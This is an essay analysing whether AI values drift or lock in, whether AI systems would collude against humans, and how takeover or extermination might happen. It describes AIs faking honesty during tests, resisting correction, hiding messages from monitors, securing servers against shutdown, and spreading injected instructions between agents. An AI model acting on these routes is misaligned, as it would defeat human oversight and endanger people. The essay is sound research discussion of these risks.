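Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, could perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many different values. They also argue that institutions built on AGI could competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This would be an extreme case of lock-in, in which some values or institutions hold power so securely that they persist for a very long time.

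The argument that an AI's values could be preserved perfectly relies on ordinary computer engineering. Suppose the values are stored in a file of 10¹² bits (125 gigabytes), enough for a language model with about 60 billion internal numbers, and that copying gets one bit wrong in every 10¹⁵. Each copy would then introduce an average of 10¹² / 10¹⁵ = 0.001 errors. If each copy is made from the previous one and nobody corrects any errors, the chance that 1,000 copies in a row introduce no errors is about 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one error.

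A simple check removes nearly all of this risk. Before copying the file, the computer calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit in the file. If the copy's checksum differs, the computer deletes the copy and tries again, which would happen about once in every 1,000 attempts. With a good 256-bit checksum, a random error has roughly a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of going unnoticed.

Redundancy can repair damage as well as detect it. With three copies of the file and a majority vote on each bit at every renewal, an error survives only if two copies have the same bit wrong. The chance of this is about 3 × (10⁻¹⁵)² for any one bit, and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ per renewal for the whole file. After a billion renewals, the chance that any error has survived is about three in a billion.

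These figures assume that errors in different copies are independent. A software bug or an attacker could alter all three copies in the same way, and the vote would not correct the error. Finnveden and colleagues accept that worldwide catastrophes or intelligent action could still interrupt a stable institution. Random copying errors are still a poor explanation for a change in values. Most would alter one number among 60 billion by a tiny amount, and a serious one would be more likely to break the AI than to give it a coherent new goal.

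The other sources of drift are harder to correct, because error correction needs a reference copy and a way to compare the new version with it. A computer can compare two files bit by bit, but it can't compare an old AI's aims with those of a successor that works differently inside. Someone has to judge the successor by its behaviour, and Müller and colleagues have already given reasons to distrust such tests. An AI that wanted to pass on its goals would have the same difficulty checking its successors' goals that humans have checking its own.

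An AI could avoid value drift by never learning anything or building a successor, but then it would fall behind. A more practical option would be to freeze the original and regularly consult it about what its working copies and successors are doing. But the original would need to understand the questions, and after a few thousand years its knowledge might be too outdated for it to be much use.

Checking each new generation for changed values also takes time, which is a disadvantage when an AI has rivals. If it makes careful lineages spread even 1% more slowly than careless ones, the careless ones eventually displace them, as in the earlier example. Goal preservation is therefore most plausible for an AI with no serious competitors. Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI would make goal preservation technologically feasible, but AIs in a crowded market might never achieve it.

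### Machines that wear out

A perfect file is also useless if the machines that read it break down. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, considers spacecraft that would land on an asteroid, build copies of themselves and send the copies on to other stars. He draws on cell biology to try to explain why nobody has found one in the solar system.

Cells build proteins with ribosomes, which are themselves partly protein, so inaccurate ribosomes build worse ribosomes. If accuracy is below a critical threshold, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses, a collapse biologists call an error catastrophe. Above the threshold, where living cells normally stay, the error rate settles at a stable level.

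In Kowald's toy model, the probes are below the threshold. Each generation loses 5% of its function, so after n generations a probe works at 0.95ⁿ of its original level. It can no longer reproduce once this falls to 10%, which happens after 45 generations. Replication also slows down over those generations. The probes take 29,000 years to spread 100 light years from home and another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and they never get beyond 225 light years.

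The probes' values do not change in this model. Kowald assumes that they will never question their mission, and errors build up in their hardware while their software stays the same. The model suggests that, over long periods, a lineage of machines that copies itself inaccurately may break down before its values have had time to become dangerous to humans.

But Kowald accepts that a probe could avoid the catastrophe. He argues only that nobody would bother to build one, because designers who live for a few thousand years at most want quick results, and quality checks take time and hardware. An AI lineage that designed its own successors might not share that impatience. His model also leaves out selection. A line of probes that lost 1% per generation instead of 5% would last 230 generations, so the most accurate copiers would still be spreading long after the others had stopped.

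### The argument from sheer time

Even a small yearly risk can make disaster likely over a long enough period. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that AI values change in a way that leads to human extinction. The chance that this happens within 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over 10,000 years, it is more than 99.99%.

This calculation holds only if the yearly risk stays the same. If the risk starts at 0.1% but halves every century, the chance over 1,000 years is only about 18%. Over a million years it is still about 18%, because the combined risk of all the later centuries is tiny. The length of the period matters much less than whether the risk falls, and how fast.

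The risk could fall if people learned to detect drift, or if AI systems became good at preserving values that protect humans. But it could also rise if people kept handing control to AI, since each handover would leave them less able to correct a change they disliked.

Lock-in can also end value drift. Suppose that each year AI systems have a 0.1% chance of locking in values that lead to human extinction and a 0.3% chance of locking in values that protect humans, and that whichever happens first is permanent. After 1,000 years, there is about a 98% chance that one or the other has happened. Because the protective outcome is three times as likely each year, the chance of extinction never exceeds 25%, however long the period. If the two figures were reversed, it would approach 75%.

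If Omohundro is right, AI values could drift at first and then become fixed without anyone planning it. Early systems would have no clear goals to protect, so their values would change easily, while later systems would have clear goals and guard them. Most of the drift would therefore happen early, and what mattered most would be which values the systems had when it stopped.

### Values that change without AI

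In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) doubts that changing values are a special problem with AI. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By his summary, they argue that how evolution or training shaped a mind is a poor guide to what it will want in new circumstances. Nobody could have predicted from natural selection, for example, that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. Likewise, they argue, nobody can predict what today's AI systems will want once they are powerful, and most of the things these systems could want would lead them to kill us.

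Hanson objects that this argument applies equally to any descendants who change through selection or training, including human ones. Culture makes human desires quite pliable, and values have changed a great deal without AI. Nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or chose the ways of life that followed.

He also questions whether people must get AI values right at the start, since there might be a long period in which they respond to what AI systems do and reward the behaviour they like. He thinks we can probably learn something from an AI's training about what it will later want. In a comment on a repost of his essay, Falk Lieder argues that a taste for ice cream was predictable, since an animal that evolved to detect sugar will respond to new sources of it. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replies that one could hardly have predicted poetry or monasticism in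 the same way.

Hanson is right that change alone does not make AI descendants worse than human ones. But human descendants, however strange their opinions, will probably still need breathable air and food. AI systems need neither, so their values can change in ways that are more dangerous to humans. The speed of change also matters to people alive now, although Hanson sees no reason to care about clock time as such. Most of them will live to see the result if values become unrecognisable in ten years, but none will if it takes 3,000.

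Fixed values are not necessarily desirable, because goal preservation protects bad starting values as well as good ones. An AI that resists the arsonist will also resist a developer trying to correct a mistake, since both want to change its goals. If the water AI cares too little about illness when it becomes able to guard its goals, it will go on caring too little. Hanson's long period of responding and rewarding requires AI systems to remain open to correction, which also leaves them open to some kinds of drift.

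### Drift does not converge

Undirected drift spreads the values of AI lineages further apart over time, but it doesn't push them towards any particular view of humans. In a simple model, every lineage has a score for how much it cares about human survival, and a coin toss moves the score up or down one point each generation. After 100 generations, the average score will be about where it began, while a typical lineage will be about ten points from its starting point, with roughly as many above as below. After 10,000 generations, the typical distance will be about 100 points.

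A coin toss may overstate the chance that an AI's values would stay friendly to humans as they drift. Caring about humans properly is complicated, and random changes to something complicated usually damage it. Drift could therefore leave many lineages indifferent to people, which would be enough for the second premise of the extermination story. But random changes are also unlikely to produce a goal as specific as wanting every human dead. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include calculating the decimals of pi and counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. A lineage that drifted into either goal would be indifferent to people as such.

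Suppose that 100 lineages drift independently, and each has a 1% chance of coming to want humans dead. There is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will, but the expected number is one, and the chance that most of them will is practically zero. A lone hostile lineage could still be very dangerous, though up to 99 others would not share its goal.

Many lineages would arrive at the same hostile goal only if something pushed them in the same direction. Selection could do this if hostility or disregard for humans helped a lineage spread, and so could shared training. If all 100 systems are copies of one model, and that model has a 1% chance of turning hostile in a way that every copy inherits, the chance of any hostility is 1%, compared with 63% if each system had an independent 1% chance. But in that 1% of cases, all 100 systems are hostile at once.

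Lineages with different final goals could also behave alike because they share an incentive. Bostrom argues that agents with almost any final goal have reason to acquire resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to themselves and their goals. He adds in a footnote that humans might be threats and certainly are physical resources. An AI that calculates pi and one that counts sand could then both have reason to get rid of humans.

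If that is correct, the danger depends very little on drift. The AI that calculates pi would have the same reason to remove humans on its first day as after a thousand years, and would only be waiting until it could. Bostrom describes an agent that promotes human welfare for as long as this serves its goal, then turns on people, with its values unchanged, when it expects to do better by destroying them. The same incentive would also give each AI a reason to fear the others, since a powerful machine with different goals may be a much greater threat than any human.

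## Whether many AI systems would act together against humans

To unite and exterminate humans, AI systems would have to be selfish towards humans but loyal to one another. Selection doesn't obviously produce that combination, because AI systems also compete with one another for chips, electricity and customers.

Kinship partly explains why AI systems might act together, because under Hamilton's rule selection favours helping one's own copies. But it would not favour helping an unrelated model over helping a human, so kinship alone would produce several hostile groups.

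Competition could make the clans worse allies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and 43 co-authors, argues that competitive training could give AI systems traits that evolution may have given humans, such as vengefulness, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders. This might happen if developers keep the agents that beat others, so that each agent benefits when its rivals lose. Spiteful agents would be dangerous to each other as well as to people.

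Selection doesn't always destroy cooperation, though. Hammond and his co-authors describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which AI agents repeatedly played a game that tempted them to exploit their partners. Later generations could inherit the most successful strategies. Agents running Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. Those running GPT-4 began at around 70% and declined, and those running Gemini often fell below 60%. The experiment used only one game and models that are now old, but it suggests that the outcome depends on a population's initial character as well as on selection pressure.

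### When joining pays

Take an AI that values a successful rebellion at 10, a failed one at −90, because humans would delete or retrain it, and staying out at 0. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, it gains by joining only if

10p − 90(1 − p) > 0,

so p must be above 90%. An AI with less to lose needs less confidence. If humans plan to delete it next month anyway, failure might cost it only 10, and it would join at anything over 50%.

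If the world's AI systems are divided into 50 independent groups, all of which have to take part, and each has a 95% chance of joining, the chance that all 50 join is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A group that calculated this would stay out, because 8% is far below the 90% confidence it needs. For a group to be 90% confident that the other 49 will join, each of them would have to be about 99.8% likely to do so. But if the 50 groups are copies that always decide alike, the chance that all of them join is 95%, and a copy that decides to join can be sure the others will too.

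The answer also depends on how many groups the plot needs. If any 45 of the 50 are enough, the chance rises from 8% to about 96%. But if each group that stays out has a one in five chance of exposing the plot, and a single report stops it, the overall chance falls to about 60%.

Humans could encourage such reports by rewarding them. If an AI expects a reward worth 5 for exposing the others, the expected value of joining must be above 5 instead of above 0, so p must be above 95%. If the reward is worth more than 10, reporting is better than joining even if success is certain. This works only if humans have something the AI systems want and the AI systems trust them to provide it.

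### Copies and near-copies

Real AI systems fall between 50 independent groups and 50 copies. Only rich organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, so Hammond and his co-authors expect many agents to run on a small number of similar ones. Even competing developers train their models on much of the same data. A flaw that turned one model against people might therefore appear in several others.

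Similar agents might also cooperate without communicating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. An agent facing a near-copy of itself can reason that the other will probably make the same choice, and that it should therefore cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality in 1983. Philosophers disagree about whether it is sound, since neither player's choice causes the other's. However, whether AI systems would plot together depends more on whether they will reason this way than on whether the reasoning is sound.

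Copies of a model can still disagree when they have different jobs. If one copy manages a bank's accounts and another audits them, they read different documents and follow different instructions, so they may decide differently. The similarity between copies can also protect people, because if one copy would refuse to join a plot, the rest probably would too. Loyalty among copies doesn't extend to unrelated models, though researchers have begun to test whether models will protect other models.

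### Promises between AI systems

Unrelated AI systems could agree to remove humans and divide what was left, but the weaker ones would know in advance that the strongest could later break the agreement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mentions a similar explanation of the First World War, in which Germany feared Russia's growing power and Russia had no way to commit to not using that power later. A weak AI might likewise prefer a world under human control to one under a stronger AI.

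AI systems may have better ways of making their promises binding than governments do. They could read one another's code, or run a copy of a potential ally in simulation to see whether it cheats. So far this is mostly theory. The code of a language model consists largely of billions of numbers that nobody fully understands, and another AI might not understand them either. If AI systems could understand them, they might also be able to prove their good intentions to humans.

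Wei Dai, in a comment on Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), suggests that AI systems could go further than making promises to each other by combining their utility functions and becoming clones. This would spare them the coordination costs that humans have. He thinks some countries might let their AI-run companies merge to gain an economic advantage. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) also predicts that AI systems will move towards something like a shared goal, but only after a period of unpredictable length, during which humans might have some bargaining power.

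Binding commitments can also start fights. If two AI systems each irrevocably commit to taking most of the spoils, neither can back down when it learns what the other has done.

### A common enemy

Having different goals doesn't rule out an alliance. If humans were eventually going to shut down both the AI that calculates pi and the one that counts sand, each would get nothing by waiting. If the two systems instead got rid of humans and tossed a coin for the planet, each would have a 50% chance of getting everything it wanted. Both should prefer the coin toss, even though neither cares about the other's goal. They would refuse only if each minded the other's victory about as much as it valued its own.

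But an AI can also ally with humans. If the AI that counts sand expects the other to cheat on the coin toss, it may do better by helping people defeat it and accepting modest terms. An AI that cares even slightly about human survival has another reason to side with us. Rival developers also have a commercial motive to let their systems catch misbehavior by a competitor's system, since a scandal at one company sends customers to another.

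AI systems that share an interest in freedom from human control could form several different coalitions, some of which include humans. A division between AI systems and humans is the most likely one only if AI systems can trust one another much more than they can trust people, or if people have become too weak to be useful allies.

### If they did coordinate

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems would win if they united against humans. He assumed that they would unite and set aside the question of why they might rebel. He also assumed that they were only about as capable as humans, to show that the danger does not require superhuman intelligence.

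Karnofsky's argument depends on how many copies of an AI model could run at once. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy. For example, if training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ per second, or about 3 × 10²¹ per year, the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate was several hundred million copies, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

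Humans could try to switch off the data centres. Karnofsky thinks the AI systems would prepare for this by acquiring property and servers that were safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies to rent the property and servers, or make a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work. Once secure, they could build weapons or take control of existing ones. He doesn't expect a balance of power between companies or countries to help, because the AI systems on every side would be working together.

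However, a large group poses little threat unless its members coordinate. The world has about 800 million left-handed people, far more than all its soldiers, but nobody expects them to revolt, because they have no common cause and no way to plan in secret. Copies of an AI model might have both. Karnofsky assumes that they coordinate, and his conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. In the earlier example, he gives reasons to think that p would be high if everyone joined, but he doesn't show that everyone would.

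### Diverse systems with separate jobs

Eric Drexler argues that people can prevent such coordination by design. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapts an argument from his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) about systems that answer questions at a superhuman level. He allows that any of them might try to deceive people, and asks what would make a joint deception fail. He contrasts two sets of conditions:

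| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plot that can succeed without everyone | A plot that one defector can ruin |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Few, restricted channels |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | One-off decisions and limited visibility |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | No shared knowledge of the situation |

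Drexler thinks the conditions on the right are practical and often useful anyway. A company that wants a good plan can ask several different systems to propose one, and others to find faults in the proposals. A system that is kept in use because it finds deceptions has no obvious reason to conceal one. Humans choose the plan, specialised agents carry out its parts, and separate systems monitor the budget and the results. None of these systems needs to know everything or communicate with all the others.

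A common reply is that twenty systems much smarter than their designers would find a way to cooperate if they all gained from it, whatever the designers intended. This is a serious worry if the systems want things in the wider world and know enough about each other to strike a deal. Drexler argues that designers can deny them that knowledge, and can use systems that perform a bounded task and then stop. He has shown that collusion isn't inevitable, but not that companies will choose the designs that prevent it, and many commercial agents share a base model, keep memories and communicate over the internet.

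Restricting communication may also be difficult. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes tests in which one language model hid a message for another in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5, and GPT-2 couldn't do it. The models succeeded more often when they shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked. But researchers had instructed the models to hide the messages, so the tests didn't measure how inclined they were to do so on their own.

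AI systems could even form a bloc without any agreement. Gu and colleagues (2024) simulated a network of up to a million AI agents and found that a single doctored image could spread harmful instructions from one agent to the next. The number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, reaching a million would take about 20 steps. The affected agents would act together, but they would serve the purposes of whoever wrote the instructions, which might well be a human.

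Hammond and his co-authors define collusion as secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and note that simple algorithms can have the same effects without any intent. After German petrol stations widely adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. The algorithms had probably learned that undercutting each other was unprofitable. The stations' owners gained at drivers' expense, so this was hardly an example of machines acting together against humans.

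The report also considers whether a group of AI systems could have a goal that none of its members has, as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite plans. In 2025 it identified no clear and dangerous example among advanced AI agents, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 may be a candidate.

Drexler doubts that a sensible AI would attempt a takeover. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he pointed out that taking over the world would mean overthrowing China's government, probably on the first attempt, despite surveillance and AI systems whose abilities the attacker doesn't know. He argued that an intelligent system would advise against such a risky plan. This is the same reasoning as the 90% threshold, and it is less reassuring over a long period because an AI can wait until the odds improve. Drexler worried more about people using AI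 to gain power, and about arms races that end in war.

### Losing control without a bloc

AI systems could also end up with most of the power without forming a bloc. Christiano describes two ways this might happen. In one, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and the results drift away from what people wanted, which was less crime. A police system can reduce reports by preventing crimes, but also by hiding them or discouraging complaints. For a while, people notice and write better rules. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to correct, and society pursues profits, approval ratings and crime figures that no longer measure anything people care about.

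In the other, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well during tests because that is how an AI gains influence, so rewarding systems that seem honest also rewards those that are good at seeming honest. Each system waits until misbehaving would gain it more influence than behaving well, so they don't need to plan together. A war, natural disaster or major cyberattack could lead thousands of them to misbehave at once, because humans would be too busy to punish them and each system that misbehaved would make it safer for the next to do so.

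Automated systems can quickly make a crisis worse, as trading algorithms already have. In May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash, although later studies concluded that they didn't cause it. Prices soon recovered. Christiano expects the crisis in his scenario to be worse because the influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards, and people might be unable to remove them.

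Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He is hopeful in part because developers improve models gradually, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to fake it. Small failures might also alert people in time, although he worries that if each one is fixed promptly, nobody may be alarmed enough to prepare for a large one. Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording led readers to imagine a disaster without robot armies. Shulman thinks systems that seek influence would eventually control or build military forces and use them against humans. The outcome would then be much like the one in the extermination story, but the systems would not have conspired beforehand.

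Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, thinks the danger comes from processes rather than particular systems. In his 2021 story, companies automate their management one after another and trade more and more with each other. As in Hendrycks's account, careful companies lose out to careless ones, so replacing a bad AI with a good one changes little. The companies eventually use up things that humans need and machines don't, including clean water and oxygen. If each AI served its owners faithfully, it would warn them that they were about to suffocate. Critch's scenario therefore requires the owners to be unable to agree on a limit even after the warning, or to have lost the power to enforce one.

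*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain how people would lose that power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. A café sells people coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose that income and businesses have less reason to produce what people want.

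The same change would weaken people's other means of influence. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less need to keep its citizens content. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder to pass laws that protect workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but have less and less say in decisions, and a severe one, in which people can't afford food, land or energy because AI systems outbid them. They think the process could plausibly end in extinction without AI systems coordinating to seize power.

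Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. He says they describe feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that would slow it down. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. He also points out that expectations can change events, as when a rumour that a bank is failing makes customers withdraw their money, which ruins the bank. People who expect to lose their influence to machines may strike, vote, riot or ban the machines long before that happens.

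This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people watch their own decline without fighting back. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries and companies that resist would lose to those that don't. Both sides could be right at different times. For example, dockworkers can shut a port by striking, but not once machines unload the cargo.

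## Whether AI systems in power would choose to exterminate people

AI systems that held most of the power on Earth would still need a reason to kill everyone. Writers have suggested four: people could be a threat, they could be using resources that the machines want, they could need an environment that doesn't suit machines, or the machines could judge that biological life ought not to exist. Killing people to remove a threat or on moral grounds would be extermination. Taking their resources or changing their environment could also kill them, but usually as a side effect.

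### Removing a threat

Nate Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. People alone might stand no chance against the AI in power, but a new superintelligence with different goals could be a serious rival. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take humans apart than to watch them forever, since they would keep trying to get around the surveillance.

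An AI could prevent people from building a rival with fewer resources than it would take to exterminate them. People need advanced chips and a great deal of electricity to build a superintelligence, so an AI that controlled the chip factories could stop them without killing anyone. In a comment on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion by spending less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggests assigning several superintelligent police to each person, which would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

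These replies assume that the AI is already secure. Christiano thinks a weaker AI might kill many people during a takeover, either to carry out a threat or because it had no other way to stop them from fighting back. The motive to kill therefore weakens as AI systems become surer of winning. Even an insecure AI might want to keep some people alive as allies.

### Taking resources

Yudkowsky once wrote that an AI would neither hate you nor love you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Soares adds that plants and animals are full of energy. He recalls, from a calculation he hasn't checked in years, that burning the living things on a square metre of Earth yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If that held for the whole planet, burning all life would release about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, an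 amount the Sun gives off in less than a thousandth of a second.

Soares replies that an AI could both burn the forests and harvest the Sun, and that the extra energy would let it expand a little sooner. On the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2025, he said that if AI systems don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, and leave the Earth to freeze in the dark. Leaving a gap for the Earth would cost very little. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius R, while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is the distance d between them. The share of sunlight that hits the Earth is

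πR² / 4πd² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.50 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth with the same share of the luxury-goods tycoon Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is $77.18. Arnault can easily afford to send you $77.18, but he won't unless he wants to. If an AI did want people alive, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because a human body runs on about 100 watts. Eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

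People might hope to get their sunlight by trading with AI systems. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns by itself, and Sylvania needs 50. Freedonia is faster at making both, but specialising and trading cuts Freedonia's time to 25 hours and Sylvania's to 45.

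This calculation assumes that Sylvania will go on existing. A purely selfish Freedonia would take Sylvania's land if it were able to and could produce more with the land than it gained from trade. Horses could still pull things after the invention of the car, but their work was often worth less than the cost of feeding them.

An AI might also value something that people provide, such as art or truth. Yudkowsky and Soares address this possibility in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Humans are fairly symmetrical and make symmetrical things like car wheels, but the AI could rearrange people's atoms into something more symmetrical or into a better wheel factory. Even if it had a use for humans, it would have no reason to keep them free or happy, just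 as egg farms use chickens without keeping them free or happy.

All this requires at least one powerful AI that never stops seeking more resources. Yudkowsky expects one because companies will keep building systems that work harder. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

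### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano agrees that an AI completely indifferent to humans might kill everyone, but he doubts that AI systems would be that indifferent. He guesses that killing humans would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay, since keeping the Earth livable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. Because the gain is so small, even a faint preference for or against humans would decide whether the AI spared them.

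A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100. Human societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping people they hardly care about and respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify being confident an AI wouldn't care even this much about the civilisation that made it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI would have to care in the right way. It might want to preserve people but edit them first, as humans might edit the nastier parasites out of nature. It might grant every wish without safeguards, and humanity would end the first time someone wished for it. Or it might decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

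Most of these futures are terrible, but several still include people. An AI that confined humanity to a small habitat and governed it by the values of the 2020s until the stars went out would not have exterminated anyone. Soares doesn't count replacing people with an improved imitation as sparing them, so he and Christiano disagree partly about what counts as survival.

An indifferent AI might also spare people because someone else cared about them. It could expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans, or who would treat it worse if it had killed its makers. It might suspect it was in a simulation run by someone who wanted to see how it would behave once it thought it had won. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance that sparing people will earn it a reward as large as everything it owns. If sparing them uses a billionth of what it owns, the expected reward is 1,000 times what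 it gives up.

A hidden judge could want anything, so this reasoning works only if judges who prefer living humans are more common or more generous than those who prefer dead ones. Christiano thinks they might be, because creatures that evolved tend to care about their own survival and might make such arrangements in advance. Soares finds these arguments relatively implausible, though he doesn't confidently rule out humanity ending up in an alien zoo.

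In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of all living people would die, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He thinks there is roughly an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. But a small motive might not be enough if they were impatient, were racing against rivals or never got around to acting on it.

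Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of human extinction if AI takes over. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 of those percentage points, killing during the takeover for about five, and AI systems that actively want to kill people, or do something equivalent to them, for about four. Deliberate extermination therefore makes up well under half of his estimate and would happen in less than 10% of takeovers. He calls his analysis low-effort notes on a speculative topic. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, he gave figures that implied a one-in-three chance of extinction, then lowered them.

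One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the outline of his argument but gave only a 10% to 15% chance that AI systems would have even a small motive to spare people. The reader argued that if developers had succeeded in making an AI care about living humans, it probably wouldn't have taken over. This is a good reason not to assume that AI systems in power would be as kind as AI systems in general.

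### Two competing states

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. If one AI expands a few days sooner, AI systems as a whole gain almost nothing, but that AI may get a much larger share. The Scientific American article describes two AI-run states under the same competitive pressure, one devoted to its people and the other more interested in acquiring resources. The article says the competitors needn't be states, because the competition is what matters.

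The danger this pressure poses to people depends on how a state pays for them. Suppose two states start with the same output, and each one's output grows each year by 10% of whatever it reinvests. The first spends nothing on people and grows by 10% a year, while the second always spends a tenth of its output on them and grows by 9%. The second is 63% as large as the first after 50 years and only 1% as large after 500.

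But suppose a state spends a fixed 10 units a year on people, however rich it becomes. Its output never falls below 90% of its rival's, because the fixed expense only keeps it about 13 months behind. Over a long period, sharing its growing wealth with its people puts a state at a severe competitive disadvantage, while only keeping them alive puts it at a slight one.

This makes extermination less likely than neglect but doesn't rule it out. A state with 90% of its rival's output could still lose a war, and the saving from killing its people would matter most in the early years, when 10 units was a tenth of its output. A human might also make the decision. Scientific American accepts that AI may have no inborn desire to dominate, but warns that people would bring that desire to companies and other organisations that combined humans and machines.

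### Changing the environment to suit machines

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that machines would make the Earth uninhabitable even if nobody wanted them to. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material of which something is made. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out the argument in nine steps:

1. No system can completely sense, model or control its surroundings.
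2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligent AI can't foresee.
3. Some of these effects make parts of the AI more inclined to grow than it intended.
4. Selection favours the parts that grow over the parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Preventing this takes more control than any system could have.
6. The parts that best meet their own needs therefore gradually replace the others.
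7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Machines that can sustain themselves outcompete living things.
9. AI therefore eventually destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with.

People could be exterminated without any AI deciding to kill them. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen distinguishes this process from the incentive that Bostrom described, in which an AI acquires resources because they serve its goals. In Ellen's account, selection acts on chips, code and factories according to what keeps them in existence, whatever the AI's goals are. *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem cannot, even in principle, be compatible with life, and that the only way to be safe is therefore not to build one.

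Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, since nobody can predict every consequence of a large project. Step 3 is plausible for an AI with billions of parts, some of which are bound to go wrong. Step 4 is true unless the AI removes the growing parts faster than they spread, as humans did with the variant in the earlier 1% example. The summary compares such parts to cancer cells, most of which the immune system suppresses, and leaves open whether an AI would be better or worse at suppressing them than the human body.

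Ellen and other commenters on the summary agree that step 5 is the crux. The summary supports it with an analogy rather than a proof. The pressure of a gas is predictable because the movements of its atoms average out, but the paths of three bodies orbiting one another are unpredictable because tiny errors grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI can't foresee the effects of its actions well enough to control them.

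But people do control objects in three-body systems. The James Webb Space Telescope circles a point where the combined gravity of the Sun and the Earth would keep it moving in step with the Earth. It would drift away if its operators didn't fire small thrusters every few weeks. They don't have to predict its path years ahead, because they can measure errors and correct them while they are still small. An AI might control its own parts in the same way, if it could recognise a harmful change soon enough.

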